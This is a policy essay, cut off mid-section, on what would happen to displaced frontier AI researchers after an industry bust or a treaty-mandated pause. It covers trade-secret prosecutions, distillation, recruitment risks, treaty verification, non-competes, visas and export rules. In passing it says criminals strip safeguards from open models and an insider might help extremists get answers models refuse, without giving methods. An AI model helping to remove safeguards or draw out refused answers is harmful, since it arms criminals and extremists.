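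In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. He had applied to a government scheme to attract talent to Shanghai, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trial had shown the thefts to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

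Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years' supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In late 2026 the Justice Department was appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding was appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, the start-up programme that had given it seed money, and three related firms. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

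The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026) highlights the legal distinction between a Chinese company and the Chinese state. This distinction would also matter for displaced researchers, because most would presumably go to companies, and prosecutors would find it hard to prove espionage even if the Chinese government later benefited.

Americans also steal secrets for American employers. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months in prison for taking trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project as he left for Uber (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him a few months later.

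Neither man had lost his job when he took the files, so we can't infer from these cases how displaced researchers would behave. The cases also overrepresent theft by copying files, because Google could detect uploads and prosecutors could show the documents to a jury. Someone who remembered how Google connected its chips would have left much less evidence.

### Other ways to get the same capability

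A rival developer does not have to hire anyone from an American laboratory to learn from it:

| Channel | What the recipient gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods that anyone may use | Chips, and people to make the methods work |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | A finished model to run or adapt | Chips, and skill to improve it |
| Distillation | Much of a stronger model's behaviour | A model of its own to train, and access to the stronger one |
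| Smuggled chips | Computing power | Nearly everything else |
| Stolen files | Code, chip designs or weights | Chips, and usually someone who understands the files |
| Recruited researchers | Secrets they remember, and judgement about what to try | Chips and capable colleagues |

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (The Next Web, October 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

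People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (November 2026), in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...", cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China has gained more from American models than from American-trained staff. Even if distillation is only one factor, it has an advantage over recruitment because a company can start it without persuading anybody to move.

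However, distillation copies a model's behavior without transferring much of the knowledge needed to keep thousands of chips running or to choose which new training method to try next. It also requires a stronger model to copy. If a bust halted progress at the leading American companies, a Chinese developer could use distillation to approach their level, but would need its own research to go much further.

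Chips are a separate constraint. American export rules limit which ones Chinese companies can buy, and enforcement has been active. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation and that the United States has charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. A researcher who joined a laboratory without enough chips could improve its efficiency but not make up for most of the shortage.

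### How much would recruits add?

Secrets can save a company close to the frontier at most the time it would need to discover them itself. If the nearest Chinese company is around six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a recruit who brought everything an American laboratory knew could save it about six months. Real recruits know only part of that, and the company would have learned some of what they know from papers and distillation anyway.

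This ceiling applies to catching up, but an outstanding researcher also has new ideas and can prevent expensive mistakes for years, as Kuesters seems to have done at CXMT. After a bust, there would be less new work to copy, so a researcher's judgement would probably be worth more to a rival than any secret.

Two hundred recruits, or about 1% of the field, would be a large intake for one company, more than half as many people as DeepSeek has credited on all seven papers. But China trains so many researchers of its own that 200 more, spread across its whole AI industry, would make little difference unless they came from the small critical group.

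A state that started further behind would gain more time from the same recruits if it could afford the chips, but few hostile states could. North Korea or Iran might hire someone to adapt open-weight models for hacking or surveillance, but they would probably lack the chips for a frontier training run. Their recruiters would also find that many more people will consider such a job than will take it, which probably limited Soviet departures too. Wealthy AI researchers would have even less reason to go than unpaid Soviet missile engineers did.

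The greatest danger is that a well-funded company in a rival state hires a complete team. A team keeps much of the shared know-how that a single recruit leaves behind, and complete teams would be unusually easy to find at a failing laboratory. CXMT had to assemble its engineers from several countries, but a company hiring during a bust might be able to recruit 30 colleagues in a week.

### Do criminals need frontier researchers?

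Criminals already have AI that is good enough for much of what they do. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to that month's CyberScoop article "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks". The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

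Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring ("Double Trouble", Nippon.com, November 2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the number is unclear. Neither source mentions criminals hiring anyone from a frontier laboratory.

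A typical gang would probably have little use for a frontier researcher, whose rarest skill is training enormous models. That takes a data centre that no gang could easily pay for or hide. Removing the safeguards from an open model is much simpler, and many ordinary machine-learning engineers can do it. People also post modified versions online for anyone to download.

Computer security specialists would be more useful to a gang, and some have already turned to crime. Two Americans who had worked in the industry, one as a negotiator with ransomware gangs, pleaded guilty in December 2025 to taking part in ransomware attacks. AI companies also employ security staff, and a bust would put some of them out of work.

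Extremist groups are harder to dismiss, because they can attract people without paying them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists through its beliefs. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands, though it had intended to kill far more. A similar group today could use AI to fill some gaps in its members' expertise, and an experienced AI researcher might help it get dangerous answers that a model would normally refuse to give. There is no public sign that any group has tried to hire a researcher for this.

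Criminals who want something better than an open model would probably gain more from an insider's access than from an insider's skill. An employee with the right permissions could sell a password or copy a model's weights, and the buyer would need only enough chips and a competent engineer to run the weights. The risk may be highest in the weeks when staff expect to lose their jobs but can still log in.

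## How would a mandated pause differ from a bust?

Unlike a bust, a pause would make much frontier research illegal, and governments would want to know what former researchers were doing instead. The most detailed plan for a pause is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries. Its rules on training and research would determine which jobs could continue, though it has no detailed plan for the workforce.

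### What the draft treaty would ban

The limits on training depend on the number of operations (FLOP) in a run:

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developers must report the run in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only methods from an approved list |
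| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips at full speed would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The Coalition Technical Body, an agency that the member countries would set up, could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

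The limit on further training would leave the staff who improve models after their main training with much less work. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and companies could change these models only slightly under the limit.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on ways to train them outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips or ways to make them. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the technical body review it. It would be illegal to do, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

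In a bust, a laid-off researcher could continue the same work at a university for less pay, but the draft's rules on teaching and publishing would prevent this during a pause. Research on specific applications would remain legal, and the draft encourages it in areas including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

The draft leaves the exact boundary between controlled and banned research to the technical body. In an emergency, the body's director could move the boundary immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need the consent of both the United States and China. Because a lawful job could become unlawful overnight, cautious employers might avoid anything near the boundary, which would displace more people than the rules require.

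### Who could keep working?

Scher and colleagues don't estimate how many researchers could stay in AI. The shares below are assumptions, applied to the illustrative field of 20,000 people:

| Lawful work during a pause | Assumed share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Running and maintaining existing models | 20% | 4,000 |
| Building specific applications | 20% | 4,000 |
| Safety research and evaluation | 10% | 2,000 |
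| Verification | 5% | 1,000 |
| None that uses their main skills | 45% | 9,000 |

Engineers who keep thousands of chips running could move fairly easily to serving existing models, which also takes large clusters. Chip designers could work on verifying compliance with the pause. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop secure ways for chips to report what they are doing, so some designers would have plenty of work.

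The 9,000 would mostly be people who invent training methods or manage the largest runs, including many of the few hundred whom a rival would most like to hire after a bust. The pause would hit people with the most valuable skills hardest, whereas in a bust they would probably get new offers first. Not all of them would be unemployed, since a good mathematician could still work for a bank or a trading firm.

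Much would depend on what the researchers' employers did. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a voluntary pause in which a company moves its staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. The company resumes training if its rivals don't pause too, so it has a reason to keep the team together. A company under a legal ban could also move people, if it earned enough from its existing models to pay them. If a bust eliminated half of the 8,000 jobs in running models and building applications, the number of people without suitable work would rise from 9,000 to 13,000.

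A pause could displace people faster than the dot-com crash, whose effects took several years to spread through the industry. The draft treaty would put the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day and give countries 120 days to bring the rest into declared facilities. But a treaty takes time to negotiate, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary exchanges of information. Researchers would therefore have some warning, which they could use to find lawful work or move to a country that did not plan to join.

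### How governments would check

Article IX proposes that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research, and monitor where those people work. It also suggests placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies. Each member country would have an agency that explained the rules, punished violations and took reports of accidental discoveries. Safety researchers might need to make such reports, because studying how a model works could accidentally reveal a better way to train one.

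Interviewing every researcher once a year looks manageable. If each interviewer saw one person a day for 200 days a year, 100 interviewers could talk to all 20,000 researchers. Adding a million employees of hardware companies would take another 5,000 interviewers, and Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring the companies instead might be cheaper.

The draft cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, but the ISTC kept track of people it was paying, who had accepted timesheets and audits in return for a grant. The draft would let governments monitor former researchers who received nothing.

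Scher went further into the problem in June 2026 and listed 28 mechanisms for checking compliance or making violations less likely:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews |
| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods |
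| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for unpublished methods |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and established intelligence methods would probably work best against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For organisations that governments already know about, Scher prefers automated checks that call in a human reviewer only when necessary. Some chip-monitoring tools still need a lot of development.

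The preference for whistleblowers is a reason to care where displaced researchers end up. A researcher who stays in AI is more likely to hear about a secret project and recognise it than one who left for a bank three years earlier.

Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because people would fear prison and social stigma and investors would stay away. That would be a much deeper cut than most busts would cause, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. If effort were proportional to the number of people, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 researchers. Even 200 could cause trouble if they came from the small critical group.

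He also warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression, for suppressing legitimate research, or for spying on people far more than the treaty requires. That risk is small for a confidential whistleblower channel but much larger for monitoring software on researchers' work devices, both of which are on his list.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause could help authoritarian governments but argue that the current race is worse. They think the race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. Even if they are right, a former researcher would still need protection from an abusive official. The draft would let a researcher's home government supervise interviews to prevent misconduct, but some researchers would be afraid to speak honestly in front of their own government. The draft also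 promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help those who could leave the country.

### Would researchers move to countries that don't join?

The most common objection to a pause is that it would drive talent to less careful places. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which also produced the draft agreement, concedes in a November 2025 post that even a few researchers could disproportionately help a programme in a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

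Under the team's plan, the duty not to assist banned research would still apply to people who moved abroad, so they could risk arrest. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-member countries, and would fund safer jobs for them, making them more expensive to recruit. These measures would work best on people with family, property or career hopes in a member country.

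Researchers who moved to countries outside the pause would find few chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A coalition that controlled these companies could stop supplying everyone else, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete. In this respect a pause looks safer than a bust, which could make chips cheaper for careless employers just as researchers were looking for work.

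Chip controls would buy time, but how much depends on how fast outsiders learned to manage with fewer chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a country had only a hundredth of the computing it needed, the time to close the gap through better methods would be:

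*years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)*

That gives about 4.2 years at a factor of 3 and 1.1 years at a factor of 60. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the 60-fold figure on its *MIRI TGT Blog* as an estimate of "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the resources needed to match others' existing work fall. Both rates come from a period when thousands of people ran experiments on huge clusters and published many of the results. A country with few chips would probably be much slower, and the MIRI team expects it to need many years.

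Researchers who moved could still help such a country get more out of each chip, so the reply to the talent objection is good but incomplete. It also gets weaker with delay. Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, although most AI chips are still in American data centres.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei objects more broadly. On November 30, 2026 he wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that the United States should pause research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, Lifland says, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei's argument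 is strong against an American pause that China ignores, but weaker against a treaty that includes China, since the countries left outside would start much further behind.

### Researchers who reject the ban on principle

Pay and penalties may not persuade someone who believes the ban is wrong. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human existence. A researcher who shared that view would not necessarily break the law, but might feel justified in continuing the work.

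Scher treats ideologically motivated academics and researchers with few resources as one of three main groups that might break the rules, alongside secret government projects and established companies. He expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. They might also publish their work or organise events to get others to join them, which would make them easier to find than a secret state project.

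Many researchers would probably fight the ban in court instead of breaking it. In the United States, a law against teaching or publishing certain AI research would raise a free-speech problem. The closest precedent is American law on nuclear weapons, which treats design information as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule is constitutional. American researchers could therefore spend years arguing over what they were allowed to publish.

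At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scher and colleagues cite this as evidence that researchers may accept prohibitions. But the biologists wrote their own rules and could continue most of their research, whereas the draft treaty would end many AI researchers' main line of work. A pause that researchers helped to design would probably have fewer principled opponents.

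### When AI systems do the research

Laws about what people may work on become less useful as AI takes over the work. Scher points out that most AI research still needs both human experts and computing power, but computing power alone would be enough once models were good enough at research. Interviewing former employees would then reveal little. He also notes that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

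Barnett argues that if a model can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train the next one. This is a serious problem for the draft, which Scher and colleagues wrote when existing models seemed safe to keep running. Controlling use is much harder than controlling training, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few.

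The jobs in the table above depend on whether inspectors can tell ordinary use from banned research. If they could not, governments might require stricter monitoring or, as a last resort, switch off the chips. Barnett acknowledges that switching them off would remove the economic benefits of existing models. In the worst case, the 4,000 people who ran those models and the 4,000 who built applications would also lose their work, bringing the total displaced to 17,000 of the 20,000. Companies would lose their income too, so the pause would cause a bust.

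Barnett describes 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could undo each one:

| Could governments undo it? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better training methods spread; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI |
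| Yes | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections |

These are his judgements, not measurements. He recommends acting early because, he says, nobody knows where the points of no return are. Governments currently benefit from the small number of top researchers, because a secret programme would find it hard to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. That advantage would shrink if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

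A bust could make a later treaty to pause development harder to enforce, because it would scatter researchers among many employers and might put surplus chips into the hands of thousands of small buyers. But it would probably also slow improvements in training methods, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. It is unclear which effect would be larger, but a government that expected to want a pause would have good reason to track chips sold in a crash.

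### What happens when a pause ends?

Whether employers kept their researchers would depend partly on how long they expected the pause to last. The draft treaty has no end date. Member countries would hold a review conference every three years, and a country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends limits lasting five years, with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

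Finke also assumes a narrower agreement, which limits the computing used in training but lets research on better methods continue. Many of the 9,000 people in the last row of the job table could then keep working. The drawback, which Finke acknowledges, is that models would keep improving under the limit.

A fixed end date would encourage companies to keep their teams. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to expand. He does not discuss staff, but keeping experienced people would be an obvious part of that. Under a pause with no end date, few companies could justify paying thousands of researchers to wait, and most of those researchers would find other careers.

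Some people worry that the industry would never recover from a pause. Wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably mean an "AI winter", a long period of little money or interest. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. Grace is more convincing on permanence, since existing models would still show what is possible and many of the methods are public. Technology firms kept attracting newcomers after the dot-com crash, but their work was still legal, so a restart after a long ban could well take years.

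A slow restart might be safer because it would give governments and safety researchers more time to react. Finke based the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, but a company that had lost its researchers might need longer to rebuild a team. New recruits would also have no experience of the largest training runs, which would have been banned for years, though written records and AI assistants would help them learn.

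Some organizations would lose more researchers than others during a pause. A wealthy company or a government laboratory might keep a team together on controlled research, while universities and public AI safety institutes lost theirs to better-paid jobs. The organizations that could afford to wait would then restart first, and they might not be the most careful.

Meeting the conditions for ending a pause would require experienced staff. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong research field with years of success at alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend), reliable controls on misuse, and perhaps a single development project under global monitoring. If most of the 20,000 left AI for good, meeting those conditions would take longer, and the global project would have trouble finding people who had trained a frontier model.

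Scattering the workforce is a poor way to make a restart safe. Finke proposes raising the computing limit in steps, which would slow every developer that obeyed it, whether or not it had kept its staff. Judging whether each step was safe would require people who understood what the larger models might do.

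## What could governments and companies do?

Governments and companies could pay displaced researchers to do safer work, help them find other jobs, or restrict where they work next. Some employers in Britain already restrict where departing AI staff can go, but nobody has tested any of these measures on frontier researchers displaced by a bust or a pause. For each measure, it matters whom it would reach, what it would cost, what evidence supports it and what harm it could do. The costs below are illustrative calculations.

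### Paying researchers to do safer work

The draft treaty cites the ISTC and Project Overcast as precedents for paying researchers. Overcast, later known as Operation Paperclip, was a secret American programme that employed German rocket engineers after the Second World War. The draft presents it as a way of controlling researchers by paying them well.

Operation Paperclip is a poor model for an AI scheme. The engineers came from a ruined, occupied country, and at first Wernher von Braun's team couldn't leave their Texas base without an escort, so pay was only part of what kept them there. The US Army also hired them to keep building missiles, so the AI equivalent would be a government hiring a failing laboratory's staff for its own frontier programme. In a bust this would keep them away from rivals, but in a pause it would continue the work the pause was meant to stop. American officials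 also played down some of the engineers' Nazi records to get them into the country, which shows that a government may overlook people's pasts when it badly wants their skills.

An AI version of the ISTC could fund research on safety, tools for verifying a pause, and public-interest work such as drug discovery. Suppose it paid 10,000 people, half the field, $300,000 a year each:

*10,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion a year*

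Each year would cost about three and a half times what the ISTC spent on projects in 18 years. But $3 billion is less than 0.4% of Anthropic's compute commitments, so the industry's own spending makes it look small. Fewer people might need help, depending on what had put them out of work:

| Situation | People without work or suitable work | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mild slump, after three months | 560 | $168 million |
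| General collapse | 4,500 | $1.35 billion |
| Pause | 9,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Pause that halves the jobs in running models and building applications | 13,000 | $3.9 billion |

The true cost would be higher if the offer attracted people who would otherwise take other jobs. The table also leaves out the cost of computing. One H100 chip for each of 10,000 people would add about $310 million at 2025 prices, plus electricity and cooling.

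Few researchers would accept $300,000 a year during a boom. Anthropic's personnel spending in the first half of 2026 works out to about $1.2 million a year per employee, much of it in shares. The ISTC paid about five times the average Russian wage, and $300,000 is roughly four times the average American wage. But the ISTC raised its scientists' incomes, while an AI scheme would offer most people a large pay cut.

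After a bust or during a pause, though, researchers would compare the offer with whatever else was available. Someone whose stock options had become worthless might be glad of it, while someone with $10 million might join only if the work interested them. The scheme wouldn't have to match every foreign offer. Iran reportedly offered some Russian biologists at least seven times what they could earn from a grant, but few are known to have gone.

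The government could pay more to the researchers whose knowledge is hardest to replace. Giving 200 people $3 million each would cost $600 million a year. But officials would have to choose the people, and a leaked list of their names would be very useful to a foreign recruiter. Voters might also object to paying millionaires not to do harmful work.

The best evidence for paying people is the survey in which Russian scientists with Western grants were about half as willing to work in hostile states as those without them. Even if the grants caused the whole difference, they didn't stop recipients from doing weapons research the rest of the time. An AI scheme could reduce this problem by hiring people full-time. It could also check employment records, which would be more reliable than the self-descriptions that caused trouble for the US Energy Department.

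The funded research could also backfire by making AI more capable, since safety work can accidentally reveal better training methods. Reviewers would need to check for this risk before approving a project, and during a pause they would have to keep some results secret. The safety field may well be unable to quickly find useful projects and supervisors for thousands of newcomers.

### Helping people find other work

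Job matching and retraining are cheap. The job search grants of the early 1970s cost about $660 per placement, or roughly $5,000 in today's money. Help with job searches would probably benefit the broader technical workforce more than well-known researchers, who already hear about openings from colleagues. Retraining should start from vacancies, since the most successful courses for aerospace engineers were in industries that researchers had already checked for demand. A short course in installing AI systems at hospitals, for example, would be little use if hospitals weren't hiring.

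Research posts would suit people who want to keep doing science. For $1 billion, a government could fund 1,000 five-year posts at universities and public institutes, at $200,000 a year each. A five-year post is long enough to be worth moving for, though less secure than a permanent job. The main drawback is that the posts could take money from other sciences.

Many of these researchers would also need chips. Since January 2024 the United States has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. After a crash, the government could expand it cheaply. If the price of H100s fell by 80%, 10,000 of them would cost about $62 million, and buying them would keep the chips away from careless employers. Public chips could also speed up frontier research, so the operators would need to know what people were running on them.

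Visa rules are probably the easiest thing to change. A regulation that took effect in 2017 gives H-1B workers who lose their jobs a grace period of up to 60 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could probably lengthen it without Congress. Extending it to a year would give people time to find a job even if every laboratory were cutting staff. University posts are particularly useful for this group because universities can already sponsor H-1B workers outside the annual quota. In Britain, skilled workers also generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor once the government has cut their visa short.

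Forcing out a foreign expert can turn out badly, as it did with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 he lost his security clearance over accusations that he was a communist. The US government restricted his movements for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of the country's missiles. This is one case, and China might have built missiles without him. But most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States stayed there while they had jobs, so a longer grace period after a job loss would probably keep some who would otherwise have to leave.

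A longer visa doesn't have to come with access to secrets, which matters because security officials might object that some of those who stayed could be spies. Sending everyone home would certainly deliver their expertise to other countries.

### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving. Frontier AI companies can't rely on such clauses in California, where most of the American ones are based:

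| Place | Law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| California | Clauses are void, even if the employee signed elsewhere, and employers may not try to enforce them |
| Rest of the United States | No federal ban; some states ban them, others allow them or set conditions |
| United Kingdom | Enforceable only if the employer can show that the restriction is reasonable |

North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban non-competes, according to the UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court struck down the rule. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes a subsequent wave of state laws protecting healthcare workers. Rules vary in other states. In November 2026, for instance, an appeals court extended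 Colorado's penalties for unlawful non-competes to older contracts, according to Littler's *Colorado Extends Noncompete Penalties to Older Agreements*.

Two bills in Congress would restrict non-compete agreements, with very different effects on AI researchers. One would ban them for people earning under $100,000, which excludes practically everyone at a frontier laboratory (McGreevy, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*, 2026). The other, the Workforce Mobility Act, would limit them for employees generally, with some exceptions (Congressman Scott Peters, *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*, 2026).

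In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, about 5 million employees have a non-compete clause, typically lasting around six months. Courts rarely accept more than 12 months. On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised a new law on these clauses and said some companies had gone "too far" (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). He gave no details (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget that followed offered employers little more clarity (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

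AI start-ups had pressed for the change. In September, Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Syzov, 2026). The signatories wanted to end non-competes, long notice periods and gardening leave, in which an employer keeps paying someone who has resigned or been dismissed but keeps them away from work and from other employers. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to use gardening leave more if non-competes are banned.

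Paid leave would be the better tool for displaced researchers. If AI secrets lose most of their value within about a year, six months of leave would noticeably reduce what a rival could learn. The secrets lose value this way only if the field keeps advancing, so leave would protect less during a pause or a severe bust. Six months' pay at $300,000 a year comes to $150,000 per person, or $300 million for the 2,000 researchers of a failed laboratory. A bankrupt company couldn't pay that unless it had put the money in trust beforehand.

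There is decent evidence that non-competes keep people in their jobs. The Department for Business and Trade cites research that found stricter enforcement made employees stay longer, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs, and made them less likely to join young start-ups. Those employees had jobs to stay in, but for someone who has just been dismissed, a non-compete can rule out the jobs they are best at. British courts offer some protection, because an employer that dismisses people in breach of contract generally can't enforce their non-competes.

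Enforcing non-competes has mixed side effects. One study found that stricter enforcement reduced earnings by as much as 4%, while another linked it to a 14% increase in training. Researchers disagree on whether banning non-competes helps or harms innovation. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay people for the period a non-compete covers, which deals with the most obvious unfairness.

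A clause also does little good if the courts act too late, as TSMC found with Liang Mong-song, or if the new employer is in a country whose courts won't enforce it.

### Secrets, exports and free speech

Trade-secret law covers anyone who takes confidential methods or files, whatever their nationality, and costs the public little beyond investigations and trials. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court. Under the act, a judge can order a former employee not to use a secret but can't bar them from a new job merely because of what they know. This protects people's freedom to work, but it also makes the act weak against a researcher who remembers a former employer's secrets.

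Companies can do more to protect their files than to protect what their staff remember. Staff should lose access to model weights and code by the time they learn they are being dismissed. Large American employers must normally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and they can keep people at home on full pay during that time. This also helps foreign staff, because the 60-day grace period on their visas normally starts only when their pay stops. If a laboratory goes bankrupt, somebody will buy its secrets and model weights. The US government can already review many purchases by foreign investors and block those that threaten national security, but it would have to review the sale of a failed AI laboratory quickly.

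US export rules go further, since they cover people who have done nothing wrong. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people work in the same office in California. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the technology there. The rule doesn't cover permanent residents or published information. It already applies to much of the technology for making advanced chips. The government could protect unpublished training methods by adding them to the list of controlled technologies.

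That would stop some transfers, but it could easily backfire. Companies would have to exclude foreign researchers from projects or wait for licences, and some of those researchers would go home. American citizens could still share the methods with each other. A rule that took effect in October 2022 covers part of that gap for chips by requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced ones. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule for AI could apply to displaced Americans who took jobs abroad, though the government would have to find out what they were working on.

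The history of encryption is a reason not to rely on export rules. The US government treated encryption as a military technology until 1996. This probably slowed its commercial use, but it didn't keep the methods inside the country. The free encryption program PGP was in use abroad soon after its release in 1991.

Encryption also produced the clearest free-speech challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government had relaxed its rules by then, so the legal question remained open. A ban on discussing AI training methods would face the same objection, and critics could add that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice dangerous mistakes.

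A government could attach confidentiality rules to research grants. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publication. By that reasoning, rules that researchers agree to would be legally safer than rules imposed on everyone. But a researcher who has just lost a salary and perhaps a visa isn't in a good position to refuse, so the rules should be narrow and have an end date.

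One objection to restricting researchers' freedom to work is that people shouldn't lose their profession because others might misuse it. Supporters of restrictions can answer that governments already limit who may work with dangerous germs or nuclear material, and can compensate those who lose out. For example, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose or use some inventions, but gives them a right to claim compensation. This answer is much stronger for a pause than for a bust. In a bust the research stays legal, so a rule against doing it for a new employer would protect the old employer's profits as much as the public.

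### When companies act together

Companies might want to agree on how to treat displaced staff, for example by promising not to hire anyone who worked on the most sensitive projects. Such an agreement could break competition law, which protects workers as well as customers.

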